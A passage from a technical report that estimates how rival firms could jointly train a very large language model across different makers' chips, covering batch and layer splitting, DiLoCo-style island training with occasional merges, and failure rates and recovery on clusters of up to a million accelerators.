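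However, this was an easy case because the two GPUs were almost equally fast on these models, so neither had to wait long for the other. The loss curves closely matched those of the single-maker runs, but the speed tests lasted only 500 steps. The engineers also report that training often hung during development, even though NCCL and RCCL have similar commands, and that making it stable took extensive debugging.

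### Sharing the batch between unequal chips

With data parallelism, a slower site can simply process less text. Let *B* be the number of tokens in the batch, *s*<sub>i</sub> the fraction that site *i* receives, and *v*<sub>i</sub> the tokens it can process per second. The computing part of a step lasts as long as the slowest site takes:

*time = the largest value of s*<sub>i</sub> *× B / v*<sub>i</sub>

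This time is shortest when each site's share of the work equals its share of the total speed. All sites then finish together, so their combined speed equals the sum of their individual speeds.

Apple's test of its AXLearn software, described in the previous section, gives realistic speeds for a 70-billion-parameter model. The table assumes three sites with equal numbers of chips.

| Chip | Tokens per second per chip | Time spent working if shares are equal | Share that lets all finish together |
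|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 890 | 41 percent | 45.5 percent |
| Google TPU v5p | 700 | 52 percent | 35.8 percent |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 365 | 100 percent | 18.7 percent |

With equal shares, the three sites would reach only 56 percent of their combined speed. With the shares in the last column, they would reach all of it, not counting the time the exchange takes. Because those shares are unequal, the sites must weight their gradients by the number of tokens processed. If they averaged them equally, the Trainium site would have a third of the influence on each update despite processing less than a fifth of the data.

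Large batches make this division precise. In the earlier example with 500 copies of the model, each copy processes about 50 sequences per step, so adding or removing one changes its work by 2 percent. With the data-saving batch of 56 million tokens, each copy would get about 14 sequences, and adding or removing one would change its work by 7 percent. The shares are also easy to adjust during a run, so a site that slows down can receive fewer sequences in the next step.

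### Sharing the layers

In a pipeline, the faster chips get more layers. *HETHUB* (2024) describes an early system of this kind. It combined AMD GPUs with chips from an unnamed maker in a ratio of one to five, using up to 768 accelerators in total. Ordinary Ethernet at 25 gigabits per second connected the two makers' chips. When training a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the mixed cluster reached at best 92 percent of the speed expected from the two chips' separate results.

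Tang and colleagues trained a 100-billion-parameter model on four types of chip, using 256 of each. They compared the combined system's speed with the total speed of the four groups when each trained the same model alone on batches of 2 million tokens. The combined system reached 104 percent of that total with a batch of 8 million tokens, but only 77 percent with 2 million, because a pipeline is idle for longer when it has fewer pieces of the batch to work on. Partners who already train near the critical batch size could not quadruple their batch without wasting much of the extra computing.

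A mixture can exceed 100 percent because some of the chips had so little memory that, when used alone, they had to recompute intermediate results or keep data in the host's memory, which slowed them down. In the mixed pipeline, chips with more memory ran the first layers, which need the most memory. In the 1,408-chip test, giving every stage the same number of layers made the steps 26 percent longer.

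A chip may also have too little memory for the share of layers that would balance the work. *MemX* (Meng, Sun and Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which two types of chip share the 32 layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. Chip X has a peak speed of about 300 teraflops (trillion operations per second) and 32 gigabytes of memory. Chip Y has 256 teraflops and 64 gigabytes. A division based on peak speed would give X 17 layers and Y 15. In real training, X is about 1.9 times as fast as Y because its software is more efficient, so a balanced division would be 21 to 11.

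But 21 layers don't fit in X's memory. The model also takes up different amounts of memory under the two makers' software, and the division that fits is 8 layers on X and 24 on Y. Meng and colleagues measured 55 teraflops with this arrangement, compared with 70 for X alone and 86 for Y alone. At those separate speeds, X finishes its layers in

*(8/70) / (24/86) = 41 percent*

of the time that Y needs, and waits for the remaining 59 percent.

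The figures aren't fully consistent. If X is 1.9 times as fast as Y, its separate speed shouldn't be lower than Y's. And if X works 41 percent of the time while Y works constantly, the pair should reach about 115 teraflops. The measured 55 is about half that, so it may be an average per chip instead of a total. In that case the pair kept about 70 percent of its combined speed, twice the 35 percent that Meng and colleagues calculate. Either way, X should do most of the work but is idle much of the time.

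MemX, a program by Meng and colleagues, lets chips with little memory hold more of a model's layers by deciding separately for each type of chip how many intermediate results to recompute. They tested it on 20 GPUs and simulated clusters of 40 and 60 GPUs.

Rival sites would avoid most of the difficulty if each held complete copies of the model. A site whose chips have little memory could split each copy across more chips, and the site's share of the batch would depend only on its speed.

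### Evidence from mixed generations of chips

Tests on different generations of one maker's chips support dividing the batch rather than the layers. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ETH*, studied mixtures of Huawei's Ascend accelerators. When earlier systems divided a 175-billion-parameter model by layers, the slowest chips took up to 1.92 times as long as the fastest, partly because memory was limited and partly because layers are too large for fine adjustments. In a 13-billion-parameter model with five layers per stage, moving one layer changes a stage's work by 20 percent.

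Yu and colleagues' system, ETH, runs several pipelines side by side and gives each a different share of the batch. It trained up to twice as fast as the earlier systems, on as many as 1,024 chips. Its pipelines can divide the gradient in different ways from one another, as rival sites can, so ETH gathers the matching parts into large blocks before exchanging them. This made the exchange 1.6 to 2.7 times as fast as padding every chip's gradient to the same size.

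ETH may put different types of chip in the same pipeline, but distant sites would probably have to keep them in separate pipelines. Yu and colleagues tested that restriction on a mixture of Nvidia A100s and RTX 3090 gaming cards. The restriction made no difference for two of five models, but unrestricted arrangements were 17 to 36 percent faster for the other three.

For slow networks, *Zorse* (Guo, Daudjee and colleagues, 2025) instead exchanges gradients within groups of similar GPUs and connects the groups as a pipeline. To save GPU memory, it moves parameters to the host when the GPUs don't need them. It was up to three times as fast as earlier systems, but across two of Amazon's cloud regions it used only 15 to 39 percent of the peak speed of 128 Nvidia GPUs. Guo and colleagues used a pipeline between regions because rented connections are usually too slow for exchanging gradients. Partners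 with private fiber would not have that constraint. Guo and colleagues say Zorse could be adapted to AMD GPUs and TPUs, but they tested it only on Nvidia GPUs.

### TPUs, Trainium and the gap in scale

*TorchTPU*, a joint presentation by Google and Meta (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026), calls mixed fleets "the new standard". Here that means one model program can run on either GPUs or TPUs, not that one job uses both.

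The fast links between TPUs connect only the chips in one fixed group, called a slice, so they can't carry gradients to GPUs. Google's *Run Ray on TPU, Part 1* warns that a job relying on these links hangs if its workers are spread over more than one slice. Data for a GPU would have to leave through the TPUs' host machines or another part of the data center network. HetCCL's direct transfers need a few basic functions from the chip maker and a network card that can reach the chip's memory. The method isn't limited to GPUs, since one of the four makers in its tests supplied a specialized AI chip instead. It hasn't been tested with TPUs or Trainium, and the host route looks like the safer starting point.

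The largest mixed test that Tang and colleagues list used 2,432 chips of two types. Meta has trained on more than 40 times as many GPUs, and the difference in computing power is even greater. Both chip types in the test were slower than Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020 with a peak 16-bit speed of 312 teraflops. The 2,432 chips therefore had a lower combined peak speed than 190 of Nvidia's current Rubin GPUs, which would fit in three racks.

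The published tests were also short. Yu and colleagues compared learning curves over 2,000 steps and Tang and colleagues over 300, while the 100-day run in the earlier example would take 486,000. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 steps would probably not appear in such tests but would stop the long run about 49 times. HetCCL relies on the makers' libraries to handle failures, so engineers would have to add a way to detect and restart a stalled transfer between different makers' chips.

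## Can each site train its own copy and merge the copies only occasionally?

Sites can each train their own copy of the model and merge the copies only occasionally, instead of training in step. In published comparisons, training with two copies has produced models as good as ordinary training, and training with eight has come close. The method needs little bandwidth and avoids most of the problems of combining different makers' chips. But the largest model covered here has 72 billion parameters, while a joint run by rival firms would probably aim for trillions.

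### Local steps and merges

The best-studied method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe it as two optimizers, one inside the other. Let *M* be the number of islands, *H* the number of training steps between merges, and *θ*<sub>old</sub> the parameters that all islands have just after a merge. Each island takes an equal share of every batch and trains as usual with the inner optimizer. After *H* steps, island *m* has its own parameters *θ*<sub>m</sub>, and the change since the last merge is

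*Δ*<sub>m</sub> *= θ*<sub>old</sub> *− θ*<sub>m</sub>.

The islands average these changes:

*Δ = (Δ*<sub>1</sub> *+ … + Δ*<sub>M</sub>*) / M.*

The outer optimizer then treats *Δ* as if it were a gradient. It usually applies a rule called Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total *v* of past changes:

*v*<sub>new</sub> *= 0.9 v*<sub>old</sub> *+ Δ*

*θ*<sub>new</sub> *= θ*<sub>old</sub> *− η × (Δ + 0.9 v*<sub>new</sub>*)*

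Here *η* is the outer learning rate. Every island replaces its parameters with *θ*<sub>new</sub> and starts the next *H* steps.

Suppose one parameter starts at 5.0, and two islands move it to 4.8 and 4.6. The decreases are 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.3. Without momentum and with *η* set to 1, the new value would be 4.7, the plain average of the two copies. If earlier merges also lowered this parameter, momentum lowers it further. "DiLoCo: Distributed Low-Communication Training of Language Models" reports that momentum gives much better models than plain averaging.

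The islands don't exchange the running averages that their inner optimizers keep. A training run typically stores ten bytes per parameter, but the islands need to send only the two that hold the parameter itself.

The averaged change is generally not the gradient of any function, so support for the method comes from experiments rather than theory. Charles and colleagues merged every 30 steps in most of their experiments. When they varied the interval from 1 to 300 steps, merging after every step gave the worst results. Among the longer intervals, models got slightly worse as the interval grew, but the effect was weaker for larger models.

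### Sending the model in fragments

Merging every *H* steps divides the total traffic by *H*, but each merge still sends all its data at once, and the islands wait for it to arrive. A 2025 version called Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and merges them at different times. If there are 24 fragments and each merges every 24 steps, the islands send one fragment per step. They keep training while the fragment is in transit and insert the merged result a step or two later.

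The earlier example of a 5-trillion-parameter model shows how much bandwidth this saves. Its parameters take up 80 terabits at 16 bits each. One fragment is a twenty-fourth of that, so the link between two sites must carry 3.3 terabits during each 17.8-second step.

| Method | Link speed needed in each direction |
|---|---|
| Training in step, with the exchange taking 5 percent of the step | 90 terabits per second |
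| One fragment per step, 16 bits per parameter | 187 gigabits per second |
| One fragment per step, 4 bits per parameter | 47 gigabits per second |

The 16-bit version needs about 480 times less bandwidth than training in step. Some of that saving comes from sending data during computation, which training in step can also partly do. If training in step overlapped its exchange perfectly with the backward pass, which takes about two-thirds of the step, it would still need about 36 times as much bandwidth as the 16-bit version. Two of the 100-gigabit connections that Microsoft and Amazon offer between their clouds could carry the 16-bit fragments, and one could carry the 4-bit fragments.

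Google tested 4-bit compression on a model with 2 billion parameters and found that it raised the loss by only 0.09 percent (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). Compression to 2 bits raised the loss by 32 percent, which would ruin the model.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight islands spread across the United States. The links between the regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, according to the company's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). The run was about as fast as one with all eight islands in the same data center. Training in step over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower, although the researchers call this comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run in step would install more bandwidth.

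### Islands that never wait

Even with fragments, DiLoCo originally required all islands to reach each merge together, so a slow island held up the rest. Google's new version, Decoupled DiLoCo, removes that requirement by adding a central synchronizer, a program that runs on ordinary processors and holds the official copy of the model. A merge of one fragment works as follows:

1. Each island trains on its own data without pausing. After every step, it sends the synchronizer a short message with the number of steps and tokens it has processed since the last update of each fragment.
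2. When a fragment is due, the synchronizer waits until a minimum number of islands, the quorum, have reported. Google mostly used a quorum of one.
3. The synchronizer waits a little longer so that more islands can take part. This extra time is the grace window.
4. It fetches the fragment from every island that has reported and computes a weighted average of the changes.
5. It applies the outer update and sends the new fragment to all islands. Each island overwrites its own version of that fragment and continues training.

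The grace window uses time that would otherwise be spare. Google allows two training steps for each merge, so the spare time is

*2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to merge).*

Steps of 17.8 seconds, a quorum after 5 seconds and a merge that takes 15 seconds would leave 15.6 seconds to spare. The synchronizer waits for only part of that time, to leave a margin for delays. An island that misses the window is left out of that merge but keeps training, and can contribute to the next one. A broken chip stops training only on its own island.

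The weights in the average depend on how much work each island has done since the fragment's last update:

*weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)*

The second factor favors islands that use more tokens per step, because larger batches give less noisy updates. As a result, an island that processes half as many tokens per step as another over the same number of steps gets a quarter of the other's weight, rather than the half it would get in ordinary data parallelism. Partners could reduce this effect by grouping small neighboring campuses into one island or choosing a different formula.

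Averaging also makes the combined change too small, because the islands' changes point in nearly perpendicular directions. The average is shorter than a single island's change by a factor of about the square root of the number of islands, so with sixteen islands it would be about a quarter as long. For most of the model, Google therefore averages the lengths and directions of the changes separately, then combines the results. In a test with sixteen islands, this raised the average score on image tasks from 28.2 to 33.6.

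### Quality compared with ordinary training

Douillard, Rush and colleagues used versions of Google's Gemma models to compare training across eight islands with ordinary data-parallel training. The table gives average scores on seven text tests and seven image tests.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Text, ordinary | Text, islands | Images, ordinary | Images, islands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
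| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The text scores are nearly equal. The image scores are 0.6 to 2.1 points lower with islands at all three sizes. Individual tests are noisy, but this looks like a small real loss.

The loss disappeared in longer runs. After 1.3 trillion tokens, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 52.1 on images when trained with islands and 50.6 when trained without them. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens scored almost the same either way. But those runs used 200 or more tokens per parameter, while the 5-trillion-parameter example has only 20, which is closer to the 13 to 16 in the table's shorter runs. It is unclear whether the ratio or the total amount of training matters more.

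Mixture-of-experts models gave similar results. One that uses 2.8 billion parameters per token scored 67.9 on text with islands and 68.4 without them. On images, it scored 55.1 with islands and 54.9 without. This result was not certain in advance, because such models learn to spread tokens evenly among their experts, and each island could balance the load only for its own data.

Google also gave two of the 5-billion-parameter models the same further training as assistants. The one trained on islands scored higher than the ordinary model on a set of school mathematics problems, 35.4 against 23.8, but lower on a test of knowledge, 18.6 against 21.4. Acker and colleagues had found in 2025 that their variant of DiLoCo produced a worse model than ordinary training, and that further training didn't close the gap. Success therefore seems to depend on the details of the method, so partners couldn't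 assume that any version of DiLoCo would work.

Decoupled DiLoCo also lets new islands join partway through a run. In one experiment, four islands trained throughout, and others joined for periods covering half of the run's total arithmetic. Using eight islands during those periods cut the training time by 25 percent, and using sixteen cut it by 38 percent. Perfect use of the extra machines would have saved almost exactly as much time, and the scores hardly changed. Rivals could therefore start with the sites that were ready and add the others later.

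### Why different chips cause less trouble

With islands, each maker's chips add up gradients only among themselves, using the maker's own library. The only large data that leaves an island is the model's parameters. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the accelerators copy these into the memory of their host machines after every step, and the synchronizer fetches them from there, so no accelerator has to send data directly to another maker's chip. Ordinary processors do the merging.

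Differences in rounding also matter less. Every merge replaces the islands' versions of a fragment with the same numbers, so small discrepancies can't build up. Between merges, the copies drift apart because they train on different data, and that drift is probably far larger than any drift from rounding.

The partners would still need to agree on the model's design, the tokens and the number format for exchanging parameters. Every island needs enough memory for a full copy of the model. Faults also remain a danger, because the synchronizer would merge wrong parameters from a faulty island unless it could check them.

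### Google's test on two types of TPU

Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested a mixed fleet by training the 2-billion-parameter model on eight islands, four with TPU v5p chips and four with another type, probably the TPU v6e. The second type is listed as the v5e in the paper's text but as the v6e in the caption of its results table, and Douillard also calls it the v6e in the announcement.

The researchers gave the islands different numbers of chips to make up for differences in memory. Even so, the slowest island was 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10 percent of artificial variation. They then compared three rules for merging.

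| Rule | Goodput | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight islands | 84 percent | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Quorum of one, no grace window | 100 percent | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Quorum of one, with grace window | 100 percent | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without a grace window, the synchronizer usually merged the work of only one island at a time. It updated the model more often, but each update reflected much less data, and the image score fell by almost a third. With a short grace window, each merge included enough islands to restore the quality, and all the chips stayed busy.

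The run with the grace window recovered the 16 percent of machine time lost to waiting, with no obvious loss of quality. Its text score of 55.3 is not good evidence that the grace window improves quality over waiting for everyone. Most of the 0.9-point gain comes from one test of yes-or-no questions, and scores on that test varied by several points between the paper's other runs.

Rival firms' chips would differ in speed by more than 18 percent. In Apple's tests, an H100 trained a 70-billion-parameter model about 2.4 times as fast as a Trainium2 chip. But the partners could bring the islands' step times close together by adjusting how many chips each island has and how much text it processes per step. The grace window could then absorb the remaining differences.

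The test is weaker evidence about fundamentally different chips, because both types of TPU come from Google and run Google's software. The model was also tiny by current standards.

No published run appears to have merged model copies trained on GPUs with copies trained on TPUs or Trainium chips, but the method doesn't depend on one maker's software. For example, *A Step-by-Step Walkthrough of Decentralized LLM Training on AMD GPUs* (Abdul Basit and Jassani, 2025), on AMD's developer site, explains how to use DiLoCo on AMD chips.

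### What each additional island costs

The main objection to DiLoCo is that the model gets worse as the number of islands grows. With more islands, each sees less of the data between merges, and the merge must combine more copies that have changed in different ways. Charles and colleagues measured this effect by training models of many sizes on one, two, four and eight islands. The table compares the final loss with that of ordinary training on the same amount of data.

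| Parameters | 2 islands | 4 islands | 8 islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7 percent | +2.0 percent | +3.9 percent |
| 550 million | +0.2 percent | +0.7 percent | +1.7 percent |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1 percent | +0.3 percent | +1.1 percent |
| 4 billion | −0.2 percent | +0.3 percent | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2 percent | +0.3 percent | – |

Up to 2.4 billion parameters, the penalty shrinks steadily as the models grow. Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves with scale relative to ordinary training. For two islands, the larger models support that conclusion. For four islands they don't, because the penalty stays at about 0.3 percent from 2.4 billion to 10 billion parameters. (The paper prints 0.18 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model, but its own loss figures, 2.230 and 2.224, give 0.27.)

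The fitted curves were too optimistic. The curve for four islands crosses the one for ordinary training at roughly 4 billion parameters, so four islands should have done better at 10 billion, but they did slightly worse, possibly because the researchers tuned settings such as the learning rate for each of the smaller models but had to predict them for the two largest. Whatever the cause, these curves are unreliable for predicting how models with trillions of parameters would perform.

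A loss penalty is easier to judge as extra computing. According to the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted for ordinary training, lowering the loss by 1 percent requires a model about 11 percent larger and 11 percent more data, which together take nearly a quarter more computing. The 0.3 percent penalty for four islands at 10 billion parameters is equivalent to about 6 percent more computing, and the 1.1 percent penalty for eight islands at 2.4 billion to about 25 percent more. In the same experiments, DiLoCo slightly outperformed ordinary training with a single island, where the only change was the outer optimizer. If a rival firm training alone also used that optimizer, the four-island penalty would rise to about 10 percent more computing.

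Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a higher estimate from the same experiments. It estimates that training on eight islands takes 1.5 times as much computing as training on one, and extrapolates to about 6 times as much for 10,000 islands. The estimate is higher partly because it uses a formula fitted to models of all sizes, including very small ones with large penalties. The plausible range for eight islands is therefore 25 to 50 percent more computing, unless the penalty is smaller for larger models.

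A merger of rivals would face a relatively small penalty, because the penalty depends on the number of islands rather than the number of chips, and one island can contain hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Campuses close enough to be linked by fast fiber could train in step as a single island. Four firms might need only four to eight islands in all, while a volunteer project with the same computing power could need thousands.

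Google's later method may also work better across islands. In a test on a 2-billion-parameter model, Douillard, Rush and colleagues found no clear loss of quality as they went from two islands to eight. With sixteen islands, the image score dropped from 37.6 to 33.6. They expect larger models and more data to reduce that loss but didn't test this.

Islands can also use larger batches, which partly offsets the penalty. Training in step gains little from more machines once the batch reaches the critical size. Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch size grows with the number of islands, roughly as *M*<sup>0.34</sup>, so eight islands can use about twice the batch that suits one. Larger batches mean fewer steps for the same data, and so a shorter run if the partners have enough machines.

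### A 72-billion-parameter model trained over the Internet

The largest run described here used far more islands than Google's. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants around the world trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. An average of 16.9 islands contributed to each merge, with a maximum of 20. Each island was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Anyone with suitable machines could join or leave during the run, and at least 70 participants took part.

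The islands merged every 30 steps, after about 20 minutes of computing, and used much stronger compression than Google did. From every block of 4,096 parameter changes, an island sent only the 64 largest, with 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position in the block. This is 146 times less data than sending every change at 32 bits. The island saved what it hadn't sent and added most of it to the changes at the next merge, so a small but persistent change would eventually be sent. Saving the unsent changes may explain why 2-bit values worked here when they failed in Google's test.

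Each merge took about 70 seconds, so the GPUs spent 94.5 percent of the time computing. Lidin and colleagues assume each node downloads at no more than 500 megabits per second, but that can't be the limit for a whole island, because downloading about 2 gigabytes from each of up to 19 other islands would then take 10 minutes. A limit of 500 megabits per second for each of the island's eight GPUs would fit the reported time much better. That would total 4 gigabits per second, which is still a modest connection for a data center.

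The resulting model is roughly as good as older models that companies trained in single clusters. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1, compared with 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and 65.5 for LLM360 K2, a 65-billion-parameter model. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6, compared with 84.3 for LLaMA-2-70B and 82.9 for K2. LLaMA-2-70B was trained on almost twice as much data. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the models also differed in the kind of data and the training settings. The run shows that about seventeen islands can produce a respectable large model, but it doesn't show how much better a single cluster would have done with the same data.

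It also shows that partners might have to adjust settings during training. Fewer islands took part than planned, so the organizers kept the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps to leave time for the remaining data. When the loss stopped improving late in the run, lowering the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 helped.

The run's safeguards against bad contributions would help rivals who don't fully trust one another's machines. A program called a validator applies an island's changes to the model and measures whether the loss falls on a small sample of text. It also checks whether the changes help more with the data assigned to that island than with other data. If they don't, the participant may have copied someone else's work. The system also scales each contribution relative to the typical size so that one huge update can't dominate the merge. These checks could catch some faulty chips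 or compiler bugs, but they might miss small errors.

### The distance to frontier scale

The number of arithmetic operations in a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By this estimate, Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and Google's 9-billion-parameter model took fewer than 10<sup>22</sup>. The 5-trillion-parameter example, trained on 100 trillion tokens, would need 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> as a dense model, about 6,000 times as many as Covenant-72B. If it were a mixture-of-experts model that used the same share of its parameters for each token as Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, it would need about 200 times as many as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest models trained over the Internet had used about a thousandth of the computation of xAI's Grok 4.

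Epoch AI nevertheless considers training over the Internet at frontier scale technically feasible. It doubts that small developers could gather enough chips, and it expects the leading companies to prefer more efficient data centers. Rival firms that already own many chips would not have that shortage, and private fiber would give them far more bandwidth than these experiments had.

Their islands would also be far larger. Covenant-72B's typically had eight GPUs, and Google ran its experiments on thousands of chips at most and simulated larger fleets. If four islands shared the earlier batch of 206 million tokens, each would process about 50 million per step, compared with about 400,000 in Covenant-72B. Larger batches produce less noisy updates, so the islands' changes might agree more closely and be easier to merge. No published experiment has tested this near that size.

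If a very large run on islands began to learn badly, its developers would have more possible causes to investigate than in ordinary training, including the merging interval, the outer learning rate, the compression and the timing of the islands. Google's system partly addresses this by recording which islands took part in each merge and when every update arrived, so engineers can replay the run and get exactly the same parameters at every step. For a merged fleet, an exact replay would need the same types of chip and the same software on each island, because other chips would round differently.

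## How often would a run on a million accelerators fail, and what would keep it going?

At the failure rate Meta measured in 2026, faults would interrupt a run on a million GPUs about every three minutes. The run could make progress only if most machines kept training while a few recovered. Google and Meta have built systems that do this, but neither has published results from a real run on a million accelerators.

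### From one GPU to a million

If accelerators fail independently, the time between interruptions shrinks in proportion to their number. Let *m* be the mean number of accelerator-hours per interruption and *N* the number of accelerators. The mean time between interruptions for the whole cluster is

*T = m / N.*

In their account of Prometheus, Lee and colleagues put *m* at about 47,000 GPU-hours for the training of Muse Wonder. At that rate, a single GPU would run for more than five years between interruptions. A run on a million GPUs would average 169 seconds between interruptions and be interrupted about 51,000 times in 100 days. Meta has since raised *m* to more than 54,000 hours, partly through firmware fixes, which would lengthen the average interval to 194 seconds.

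Other figures from Meta give a wider range. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that is roughly 83,000 GPU-hours per interruption. For 100,000 GPUs, it gives a failure every 18 minutes, or 30,000 GPU-hours per failure. A million GPUs would average 5 minutes between interruptions at the first rate and 1.8 minutes at the second.

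In a mixed fleet, the interruption rates of the different chips add up:

*interruptions per hour = N*<sub>1</sub>*/m*<sub>1</sub> *+ N*<sub>2</sub>*/m*<sub>2</sub> *+ …*

If half of a million chips averaged 54,000 hours between failures and the other half 30,000, the run would be interrupted every 139 seconds on average, and the less reliable half would cause nearly two-thirds of the interruptions. Using slower chips also raises the rate, because a fleet needs more of them to reach the same speed. One Nvidia Rubin GPU has the peak 8-bit speed of seven Trainium3 chips, so if individual chips of both types failed equally often, a Trainium3 fleet would have seven times as many interruptions as a Rubin fleet of the same peak speed.

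### What breaks

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the best-known failure record, reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training at Meta. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours on 16,384 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. That is about 51,000 GPU-hours per unexpected interruption, close to the 2026 figure for Muse Wonder. The comparison is rough because Lee and colleagues don't say whether their figure includes planned stops, but it suggests that Meta has needed a lot of engineering just to keep the interruption rate per GPU steady as its chips became more complex.

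Hardware caused 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to Llama 3's training. Faulty GPUs accounted for 30.1 percent of the total and their memory for 17.2 percent. In Meta's later job on 32,000 GPUs, hardware again caused 78 percent of interruptions, but the share from faulty GPU computation fell to 7.4 percent because engineers had fixed specific faults and quickly removed malfunctioning GPUs. GPU memory was then the largest cause, at 22.9 percent.

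Meta kept effective training time above 90 percent for Llama 3 and at 95 to 97 percent in the 32,000-GPU job. Its engineers calculated that the same recovery method would reduce effective training time to only 44 percent on 100,000 GPUs, partly because restarts take longer on larger clusters.

### Saving and restarting

The traditional protection is a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the parameters, the optimizer's running averages and the run's position in the data. After a fault, operators replace the broken machine, every machine reloads the last checkpoint, and the run repeats the work done since that checkpoint was saved.

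Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means repeating more work. Let *s* be the time that one save stops training and *τ* the time between saves. On average, a fault strikes halfway between two saves, so the share of time lost is about

*s/τ + τ/(2T).*

This is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives the standard formula for the best interval:

*τ = √(2 × s × T).*

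With 10-second saves and 169 seconds between interruptions, the best interval between saves is 58 seconds. The run spends about 17 percent of its time saving and another 17 percent repeating lost work, so it loses about a third, not counting restarts. In the earlier example with 17.8-second steps, the machines would save about every third step.

Engineers can shorten the pause by copying the model's state into the host machines' memory and writing it to storage while training continues. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, describes doing this at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, where it cut the pause from 23.6 to 5.4 seconds for a model with 20 billion parameters. An early version crashed the job because the background writes competed with training traffic. If a merged run could cut the pause to one second, the best interval between saves would be 18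 seconds, and the run would lose 11 percent of its time. But storage would then have to take in the 50 terabytes of a 5-trillion-parameter model's state after every step, or 2.8 terabytes per second.

Restarts are the bigger obstacle. Meta needed up to 10 minutes to restart training on 98,000 GPUs. Finding a replacement GPU could take five minutes if no spare was ready. Reconnecting Nvidia's communication library took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds.

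On a million GPUs, another fault would usually strike before the restart was finished. If faults arrive at random every 169 seconds on average, the chance of 10 minutes without one is

*e*<sup>−600/169</sup> *= 3 percent.*

The cluster would need about 95 minutes of repeated attempts to complete one restart, and would then train for less than three minutes on average before the next fault. The real figures might be somewhat better, since idle GPUs may fail less often than busy ones. But restarting everything after each fault is unworkable at this size.

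### Spare machines

Spare servers remove the wait for a replacement. Foreman's team reserves 522 servers, trains on 512 and keeps 10 as spares. A program detects jobs that have stopped producing output, shuts them down and swaps in a spare. One Friday night, with nobody on duty, it restarted a job that had hung without an error message.

Google builds its TPU pods from cubes of 64 chips. Optical switches link the cubes, using tiny mirrors that can redirect light within milliseconds to connect a different cube. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, explain that a pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and still have 16 spare cubes, or 11 percent of the pod. Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* says companies can end up buying 10 to 20 percent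 more hardware than they need, as a buffer.

A run on a million GPUs might need a smaller share of spares. At Meta's rate, it would have about 510 interruptions a day. If each one put a rack of 72 GPUs out of service for a day, about 37,000 GPUs, or less than 4 percent, would be unavailable at any time. Many faults need only a reboot, so the true number should be lower. In a merger, though, each site would need its own reserve, because a spare TPU on one campus can't replace an Nvidia GPU on another.

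### Continuing without the failed group

Each data-parallel group has its own copy of the model, so the others can continue if one fails. Google used this to train Gemini 2.5 through hardware faults that interrupted the run several times an hour. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the system dropped the affected slice of TPUs, regrouped the rest and continued at about 97 percent of full speed while the slice recovered. Each fault delayed training by tens of seconds, compared with 10 minutes or more when the whole run had to wait for healthy machines. The TPUs spent 93.4 percent of the run computing. About half of the remaining time went to regrouping and half to rare cases in which regrouping failed. Repeats and rollbacks made up 4.5 percent of the computed steps, so about 89 percent of the run went to steps that counted.

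Meta tested a similar method on 98,000 GPUs, divided into 12 groups across four buildings. Ordinary processors keep track of which groups are present, because GPUs are poorly suited to this task, while the GPUs send and add up the gradients. A returning group copies the current model from a healthy group while the others train. At the end of that step, it contributes a gradient of zeros to the total and applies the same update as the other groups. This brings it up to date without repeating the steps it missed. Meta needs stored checkpoints only if the whole system fails, so it saves one every 100 steps.

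Meta calculates that this raises effective training time on 100,000 GPUs from 44 to 80 percent, assuming each failure stops all groups for a total of three minutes. In the test, dropping a group alone took about three minutes, and readmitting it held up the others for another 100 seconds. The engineers traced 90 seconds of this delay to two software problems and found solutions, but had not yet repeated the test. With the measured delays, effective training time would be about 72 percent.

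Missing groups don't seem to harm the model. In tests on 256 GPUs, Meta's engineers repeatedly removed up to three groups at once, sometimes for thousands of steps. The training loss fluctuated more but returned to normal. It fluctuated less when they lowered the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the share of groups still running.

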